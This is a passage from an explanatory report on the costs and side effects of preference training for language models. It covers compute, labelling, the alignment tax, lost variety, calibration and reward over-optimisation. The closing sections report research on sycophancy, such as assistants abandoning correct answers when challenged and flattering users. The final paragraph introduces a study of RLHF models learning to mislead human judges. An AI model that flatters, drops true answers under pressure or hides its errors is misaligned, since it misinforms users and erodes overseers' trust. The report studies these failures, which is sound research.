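| PPO, six-billion-parameter reward model and value function | Language model, value function | SFT model, reward model | 1.37 TB | 18 |

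These figures are minimums because training also has to store intermediate results, which take more memory as answers get longer, and PPO needs memory for the answers the model is generating. Developers can save memory by storing numbers less precisely or by training only a small set of added weights.

The table shows why DPO appealed to small teams. It needs only slightly more memory than SFT, and developers can avoid even that by calculating and saving the SFT model's probabilities in advance. Sarr says DPO needs 16 calculations per parameter for each token, compared with six for SFT, but his 16 covers both answers in a pair. For each token of text, DPO needs eight, a third more than SFT. If developers generate new outputs for repeated rounds of DPO, they need extra computing to do so, but they still don't need a value function.

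The last row shows that much of PPO's extra memory use is optional. With a small reward model and value function, PPO's memory use is close to DPO's. Swamy and colleagues found that small reward models judged summaries almost as well as large ones.

### The growth of post-training

Post-training, everything a developer does to a model after the base stage, has since become the largest use of computing at leading companies. Lambert's November 2026 slides include a SemiAnalysis estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. The share used to train base models fell from 67% to 7%. Figures for the later quarters are projections.

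Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study by Josh You for the research institute Epoch AI. If about half of the quarter's spending went on post-training, post-training cost about $5 billion in those three months.

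The 55% covers all post-training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not just preference training. Lambert attributes the computing mainly to long tasks. He cites figures from Microsoft on a million attempts at training tasks in one day. An attempt at following instructions, the kind of task closest to ordinary preference training, typically took two minutes and a single turn, while a software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

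Checking models' work adds further costs. Language models grade answers that a program can't mark, and OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the cost of running those models. Lambert concludes that a complete, up-to-date training recipe is moving out of reach for most researchers. A team that only wants to change a chatbot's tone doesn't need that recipe and can still use the calculations for DPO.

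### Engineering

RLHF needs people who can manage labellers as well as people who can train models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how well candidate labellers recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with researchers. Ouyang and colleagues hired only about 40 so that they could stay in close contact with them, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The price of a comparison doesn't include this work, but without it a model can learn unintended behaviour, as Ziegler's copying summariser did.

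Training can fail in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues chose a much smaller reward model partly because they found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Lambert said on Latent Space that, in many people's experience, RLHF does not work at all without the KL penalty. He considered the individual parts of PPO understandable, but said that making them work together on several large models was messy. Xu and colleagues needed larger batches and other changes before PPO improved their programming model instead of making it worse.

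The work also has to be repeated. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons every week and trained five successive RLHF versions. The first four used only fine-tuning on the highest-scoring outputs, and Meta added PPO for the fifth. When some abilities declined, Meta put the best outputs from earlier versions back into the training data. Interconnects notes that Meta saved some effort by training the smaller chat models on outputs from the largest.

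Each version needs testing to catch over-optimisation. When Lambert was at the AI company Hugging Face, his team tried to run MT-Bench and other automatic tests after every pass through the reinforcement learning data. Automatic judges have their own biases, so developers also pay for human tests. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

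In 2023, Interconnects estimated that RLHF on the scale of Llama 2 needed a team of at least six to ten people, compared with one to three for a good model trained only on examples. Data operations managers, who buy training data for AI companies, earn more than $300,000 a year, according to circe. At $300,000 a year each, six people would cost $900,000 for six months, nearly twice the $500,000 contract. DPO and AI feedback reduce the number of people needed, but someone still has to choose the data and judge the result.

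### When a smaller model repays the cost

Preference training can save money if it lets a small model do the work of a large one. In the InstructGPT tests, labellers preferred the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, so replacing the large model with the small one saves $2 \times (175 - 1.3) \times 10^9$, or about 347 billion calculations per token. The number of tokens needed to recover 60 petaflop/s-days is therefore

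$$\frac{60 \times 8.64 \times 10^{19}}{2 \times (175 - 1.3) \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 15 billion. A service that handles a million requests a day, with 500 tokens each, would get there in a month. One with 10,000 requests a day would need about eight years.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because the 60 petaflop/s-days went into tuning the 175-billion-parameter model. If the computing needed fell in proportion to the model's size, tuning the small model would take about 0.45 petaflop/s-days, which the company would recover after about 110 million tokens. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since the six-billion-parameter reward model and value function would not shrink. The estimate also assumes that each operation costs the same in training as in use.

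Leaving out the labels makes a much larger difference in the other direction. Sixty petaflop/s-days cost about $27,000 at the earlier prices. Adding a $500,000 contract for comparisons makes the total almost 20 times as large and raises the break-even point to about 300 billion tokens. The busy service would then take about 20 months to break even, and the small one more than 160 years. Including engineers' salaries would lengthen both periods.

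Longer answers hardly affect this example. Even if the small tuned model's answers were twice as long, it would still use less than 2% as much computing as the large one. Length matters when the tuned model replaces one of the same size. Tülu 3's answer about RLHF was nearly twice as long after DPO, so generating it would take roughly 90% more computing. In that case the developer never recovers the computing used for preference training, and has to justify the training by the quality of the answers.

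The example also assumes that the two models are interchangeable. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size, so a company that needed reliable facts would have had to test it before switching. A small model trained only on examples might also have been good enough, in which case the saving would not have depended on comparisons. Today few companies would consider an untuned model with 175 billion parameters, because they can buy access to small tuned models that are far better than either model in the example.

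### Using a model that someone else has tuned

Most product teams can use a model whose preference training a large developer has already paid for. Suppose a newspaper wants summaries of a million articles, with 1,500 tokens of input and 100 of output for each. At the prices Willison lists for GPT-6 Luna, they would cost about $200, so the price of the $500,000 labelling contract would buy 2.5 billion summaries. Willison warns that prices per token can mislead, because reasoning models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each summary, a million summaries would cost $700, and $500,000 would buy about 700 million.

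A tuned model is the sensible choice when the team can describe what it wants in a prompt and check the results itself. Adding 1,000 tokens of instructions and examples to every request costs only about $100 per million requests at Luna's ordinary price, or $10 if OpenAI can reuse the stored prompt at its lower rate. The team can also change the prompt in an afternoon, whereas new comparisons take weeks to collect.

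If a prompt isn't enough, supervised training on a few hundred or a few thousand good examples is usually the next thing to try. Lambert said on Latent Space that it could still do most of what people wanted, with little computing. He advised most start-ups against RLHF unless it would give them a clear advantage in their own field. DPO was a few months old at the time. Preference training has become much easier since then, but commercial models have also become better and cheaper.

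A team has a stronger reason to collect its own comparisons when its users want something that general-purpose labellers did not reward and that the team can't put into words. For instance, a legal publisher's editors might consistently prefer some summaries of judgments to others without being able to write a rule for their choices. If those editors already choose between drafts at work, the comparisons cost almost nothing extra, and the publisher can try DPO on an open model before considering a contract with a labelling company.

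Very high volume or private data can also justify training a model, since a company may want a small one to run on its own computers. It can still start from an open model that has already had preference training and add only what its product still needs. If it uses a commercial model to write training data or label comparisons, it should read the provider's terms first. On the Latent Space podcast, the hosts recalled that OpenAI cut off ByteDance's access after reports that ByteDance had trained on GPT-4's output.

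## What preference training takes from a model's abilities and variety

Besides costing money, preference training can make a model worse at tasks the comparisons didn't cover and make its answers more alike. The probabilities the model assigns to its answers can also become a poorer guide to whether they are right. How much these effects matter depends on the product.

### Early measurements of the alignment tax

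One of the first attempts to measure the alignment tax used a prompt instead of preference training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each test question. On two sets of programming problems, the conversations lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a test of predicting words in a passage, they slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changing the format of the test had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce models' abilities.

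OpenAI found such a loss in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The table shows scores for models with 175 billion parameters, all given a few examples in the prompt. The last column shows the finished InstructGPT, which also trained on ordinary web text during reinforcement learning.

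| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without web text | RLHF with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF without web text lowered the model's score by almost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Adding web text to the training restored the SQuAD score, raised the HellaSwag score above its original level, and recovered about three-quarters of the loss on translation and one other test.

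SFT also lowered three of the four scores, so training on comparisons doesn't account for the whole drop. The table can't show exactly how much each stage lowered the scores, because the RLHF models started from a different supervised model. That model was trained on the example answers for two passes instead of 16, with some web text mixed in.

### Why web text helped more than a larger KL penalty

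Ouyang and colleagues tried to reduce these losses in their model with 1.3 billion parameters by raising the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. They raised it to as much as 100 times the usual strength, at which the 50-token answer described earlier would have a penalty of about 41 instead of 0.41. Even then, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

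The penalty applies only to the model's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were customers' requests. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves its product descriptions may also change how it translates French, and the penalty does not measure that change.

Web text covers far more of what the base model learned, so for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, OpenAI added eight passages from GPT-3's training data, or about two million in all. Each update then had to improve the reward without making the model much worse at predicting those passages. This doubled the training time and didn't protect the model indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's.

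### A gain for larger models

Bai, Jones and colleagues found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that RLHF could improve a model's other abilities. They averaged scores on seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. Without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the larger models did about as well as before RLHF. Anthropic did not mix web text into the RLHF training.

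The same pattern appeared in programming, although the labellers had compared almost no code. RLHF made small programming models worse and the largest one better. The improvement was modest, and giving the untuned model a good prompt worked slightly better.

Size alone can't explain why the two companies got different results, because the InstructGPT model that lost 18 points on SQuAD was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The test format may matter, since many of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while OpenAI's largest losses came on tests where the model writes its answer. TriviaQA, the only one of Anthropic's tests on which the large models did not improve, also requires written answers. But RLHF without web text also lowered OpenAI's score on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice.

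The small models may also have been trained on unsuitable data. Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers resembled what the largest model would write. These results and OpenAI's are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why a developer can't predict the alignment tax from a model's size.

### Whether the ability is lost or only harder to use

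*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes forgetting, in which training overwrites an ability, from the alignment tax, in which the ability remains but is harder to bring out. Most researchers use the terms more loosely, but the distinction matters to developers because a better prompt can bring out an ability only if the model still has it.

InstructGPT's results on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, suggest that preference training weakened some of the model's abilities. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the finished InstructGPT scored 15.2. With examples, the gap was only two points.

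Part of the larger gap may arise because DROP scores answers by how many words they share with the expected one. In one question, the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a chatbot writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", it is right, but only three of the 12 words match, so a plain count of shared words would give it 0.4 out of 1. Examples in the prompt show the model that it should give just the numbers.

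### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some versions learned by SFT and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by SFT lost much more.

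The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues explained the link with a much smaller network that was given images of handwritten digits. Its answer counted as correct if it was any even digit for an even image or any odd digit for an odd one.

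For example, suppose a network is given an image of a 4 and assigns "four" a 40% chance, "two" 10% and odd digits the other 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards "four" and "two" equally, so it can raise them to 80% and 20%. If the SFT examples always use "two" for even digits, SFT pushes "two" towards 100%. Both networks are correct, but the SFT network has changed much more. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that required the smallest change, the SFT network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

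RLHF may still make a model forget more than SFT does. In OpenAI's tests, the model trained by RLHF without web text did far worse on SQuAD than the SFT model. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every successful answer the same reward, whereas a reward model can score two good answers differently, so reinforcement learning can keep changing the model after its answers are good enough.

Their measure of divergence also differs from the RLHF penalty. They averaged over the original model's outputs, so the measure rises steeply if the trained model stops producing some of them. The RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's outputs, so it rises much less when some of the original model's outputs disappear. This may be one reason a larger penalty didn't solve OpenAI's problem.

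### Averaging the model with its earlier self

A developer can also repair some of the damage after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tuned a model with three billion parameters to do well on a reward model. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Of the remedies they compared, one of the simplest gave nearly the best balance between reward and ability. It takes an average of each weight before and after preference training:

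$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The recommended $\alpha$ is 0.2. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, averaging would bring it back to 0.52. The developer can try several values of $\alpha$ without retraining the model.

Lin and colleagues then let $\alpha$ differ between the early, middle and late layers of the network. They applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, an existing chatbot trained with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they say the method does not eliminate the tax.

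They also tried mixing in text from the base model's original training data, as OpenAI had. Even with four times as much of this text as preference data, the method did worse than averaging on two of three kinds of test. The added text was only about 0.01% of the original training data, which may explain why it did so little to preserve the model's abilities.

### Training on fewer comparisons

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for the comparisons that most damage a model's abilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on human comparisons about harmlessness, then tested its knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Preference accuracy in the table is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the answer people chose than to the one they rejected.

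| Comparisons used | Change in average ability | Change in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5.42 points | +8.67 points |
| A random 5% | −1.08 points | +7.00 points |
| A selected 5% | −0.93 points | +10.82 points |

Training on a random 5% of the data preserved the model's abilities almost as well as training on the selected 5%, so most of the protection came from using less data. Careful selection mainly helped the model learn more about people's preferences.

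Kim and colleagues avoided pairs in which the original model already strongly favoured one answer. The model has little left to learn from a pair if it already favours the answer people chose, and correcting it when it favours the rejected answer takes a large change to its weights. They split the data into fifths by how strongly the model favoured one answer. Training on the fifth with the strongest preferences lowered ability by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the fifth with the weakest. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also did more damage.

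Tang and colleagues found that a model that is better at judging answers may still write worse ones, so preference accuracy is a weak substitute for having people judge the model's own answers.

### The tax in recent models

In open models released since 2024, the loss of ability from preference training varies by task and is sometimes absent. Preference training made the largest Tülu 3 model worse at competition mathematics but better at exam questions. *CONGRAD* (2025) reports that its method of preference training in several languages slightly raised scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper suggests that scores rose because the model had become better at following the examples in the test prompts.

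Performance on narrow tasks can still fall sharply. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that after DPO, a model kept its ability to extract information, lost 3.52 points on a task that required JSON (a structured data format), and failed almost completely at routing. The preference data included 171 pairs relevant to the JSON task and none for extraction, so including a task in the data did not guarantee that the model would perform as well on it after training.

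Leading commercial developers don't generally publish scores from before and after preference training, so outsiders can't measure any resulting loss of ability. A company can still test a finished model on the task it needs done. Testing matters most when software depends on the output, because most users of a general chatbot may not notice slightly worse JSON, but a program that reads the JSON may stop working.

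### Why answers become more alike

Most ability tests take one answer to each question, so they can't show whether a model has started giving everyone the same answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, such as news articles for a summariser trained on Reddit posts. But when the researchers drew several outputs for the same prompt, the RLHF models' outputs varied much less than the SFT models' did.

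Stiennon and colleagues expected the KL penalty to preserve variety, but at InstructGPT's setting it offers little protection. Suppose an SFT model is equally likely to tell any of 1,000 jokes. If it switches to telling only one, the KL divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, so with $\beta$ at 0.02 the penalty is only 0.14. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a joke that people prefer to the average joke about 53% of the time scores 0.14 higher, and any stronger preference makes repeating that joke more rewarding than telling all 1,000. Real training usually stops before the model narrows this far.

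Labellers may add to the effect by choosing text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues make this argument in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), after finding that people tended to choose the more typical of two equally correct answers. They treat the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how familiar it is. If $a$ is the strength of the labellers' liking for familiar text, the reward becomes

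$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+a/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally funny and start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises each probability to the power of 3 and rescales the results to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most familiar joke comes to dominate even though it is no funnier than the others.

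Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only a different prompt. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, then picks one at random. Asking for a single joke tends to produce the most typical one, while asking for several brings back some of the range the model learned as a base model. They report more varied stories, poems and jokes, with no loss of accuracy or safety. The drawback is that the model has to generate five answers for the user to get one.

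### Where variety matters

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts tested models on tasks that depend on unpredictability. Asked for a random number, tuned models chose 7 far too often. In some games where a player needs to be unpredictable, their moves became almost completely predictable. Their poems tended to be pleasant but less original. The models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

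Switching to another company's chatbot may not bring more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests and found that different models often produced very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most wrote that it was a river or a weaver. Preference training can't explain all of this similarity, because the models probably shared much of their training text, and some may have been trained on one another's outputs.

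Losing variety does the most harm in brainstorming tools. Ten names for a café are of little use if they are all versions of the same name, or if a nearby café got the same list. Developers also need variety when they use a model to write training data or imitate a range of survey respondents. A newspaper editor using a summariser usually doesn't, because getting the same accurate summary every time would be fine.

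Programming falls in between, because a developer can generate many programs and keep one that works. Bai and colleagues drew up to 100 programs per problem from their largest model. The RLHF version was more likely than the untuned version to produce at least one program that passed the tests, however many they drew. They used the best sampling settings for each version, so this is a fair sign that the narrowing had not removed useful solutions.

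### When a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model was very well calibrated, but after post-training its confidence was a much poorer guide to whether it was right.

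The narrowing described above can cause this. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and on questions like this its first choice is right 60% of the time. If tuning cubes both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the first choice rises to 77%. The model still chooses the same answer and is right just as often, but the probability it gives that answer is now much too high.

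This would matter to an insurer that uses a model to classify claims and sends any with confidence below 75% to a person. The insurer would have caught the doubtful claim before tuning but would miss it afterwards. If tuning has sharpened every answer equally, the insurer can correct for it by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that this largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration.

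SFT can make a model overconfident too. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their models divided probability between two versions of a sentence that mentioned different social groups. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The average was 0.41 for GPT-3, 0.24 after SFT and 0.33 after RLHF without web text. For a single pair, 0.41 bits is roughly a 92–8 split and 0.24 is about 96–4. The finished InstructGPT, which was trained with web text, was back at 0.41, so the web text seems to have preserved the model's uncertainty as well as its test scores.

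Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that RLHF models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

More recently, researchers have trained models to state their confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that reinforcement learning with a simple reward for correct answers made calibration worse. They had the model state its confidence $q$ with each answer, and changed the reward to

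$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 points on average if it always claims to be certain, but only 0.24 if it says 60%. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy. It needs answers that someone can mark as right or wrong, so it would suit the insurer's classifier better than a chatbot giving advice.

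## When the preferred answer is the worse answer

High win rates are the main evidence for preference training, but a win rate only measures how often judges chose a model's output. The training can go wrong when the reward model mispredicts people's choices, because the language model then learns to write text that people don't like. It can also go wrong when the reward model is accurate, because people sometimes choose answers that are false or bad for them.

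### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Stiennon and colleagues found errors in the reward model while building their 2020 summariser. They trained several models against an early version of it, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimised, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. As optimisation got stronger, the summaries improved and then got worse, until labellers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

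One of these models had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5.2 per token. The tokens it chose were typically about 180 times as probable as they had been under the supervised model. The reward model's training data probably included very little text of this kind, so its scores for these summaries were unreliable.

### A formula for the peak

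Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many human judgements. To avoid paying for them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and measured how the true reward changed.

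The results fitted two formulas, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ is the gain in true reward. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. $R$ rises faster at first when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to fall earlier when $\beta$ is larger. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.

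The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.4, for example, the peak would be at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
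| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Beyond 148, the model would be worse than it was before training. For best-of-N sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which a developer would reach by choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

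One of their examples shows the fall. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model picked a sponge as the best of ten answers, and a tornado, described as a swirling cloud of air and sharp debris, as the best of 100. It gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the large reward model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. But the large model also gave 0.55 to a later answer about a pothole, so it is an imperfect substitute for people.

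### Stopping early

In the illustrative table, a developer who stops at a KL divergence of 9 gets 94% of the possible gain with less than half the movement. Stopping a little early therefore loses little of the gain, while stopping late can undo all of it. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the small reward model's score without improving the true reward, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

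Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when output quality has peaked. The reward model's score keeps rising after that point, so someone has to compare fresh outputs as training goes on.

Gao and colleagues also delayed the peak by using a larger reward model, which lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. If $\beta$ fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106, and the best possible gain would rise from 1.79 to 3.09. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

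Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons should help further. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. In the original example, four steps would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 4.28. That figure is optimistic because it depends on the constants staying the same in every round. Gao and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work.

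Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

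All these remedies bring the model closer to what the labels reward. They do nothing about labels that reward the wrong answer.

### Sycophancy in human comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

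These models are now old, but Sharma and colleagues also examined the comparisons behind such behaviour. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

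Optimisation can turn even a six-point preference in the data into a strong habit in the model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance of being chosen corresponds to a score advantage of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. With the KL penalty at InstructGPT's strength of 0.02, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.24/0.02}$, which is more than 160,000. No real training run gets that far, and other features count against the agreeable answer.

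Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. They gave it a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user's mistake and a truthful one that corrected it. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

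Crowd workers who judged the same kind of pair without internet access also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not always tell which answer was true.

Better instructions can't fix every labelling error, because a labeller who doesn't know whether a claim is true can't follow an instruction to reward the truth. Clearer guidance and closer supervision did help OpenAI's labellers between 2019 and 2020, but the problem then was that they rewarded copying.

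Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model selected less sycophantic answers when each conversation was preceded by a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. It was still far from perfect. They also tested an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 answers to choose from, the ideal judge chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary Claude 2 reward model. The answers came from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and sometimes none of them was truthful, so even the ideal judge could not choose a truthful one.

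### How much of it comes from preference training

More recent work suggests that preference training is only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps a minor one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They took answers from three sets of human comparisons and had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

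| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference for agreement weak, and found that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. How weak it looks depends partly on whether ties are counted. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. They acknowledge that a reward model could learn from justified agreement that agreeing is good in general.

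*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to see what training does with such data. The table shows each model's scores in order, for the base model, after SFT and after preference training. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
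| Adopting the user's opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering users who want advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT had a much larger effect, making all three models firmer about correct answers but also much more flattering when they gave advice. Later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised Olmo 3's score for adopting opinions from 81.8 to 93.5, a bigger increase than preference training caused anywhere in the table.

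Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in their example answers and original training text as well as in their comparisons. That advice seems right, but the results don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Other chatbots wrote most of Tülu 3's example answers, so SFT may have passed on habits those chatbots had learned from labellers. The comparisons for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 did not come from human labellers either, so we can't learn from these models what happens when a developer trains directly on people's choices.

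Replacing human raters with an AI judge can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote rubrics that stressed values likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. A small Llama model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played the same values down. Among rubrics based on randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Giving 14 finished models a profile of the user just before the question raised it more, by about seven points, without any training.

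### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Besides flattering people, a model could learn to hide its mistakes from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long stories. They trained models with PPO, then paid people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The judges could read the story or run the program on their own tests.

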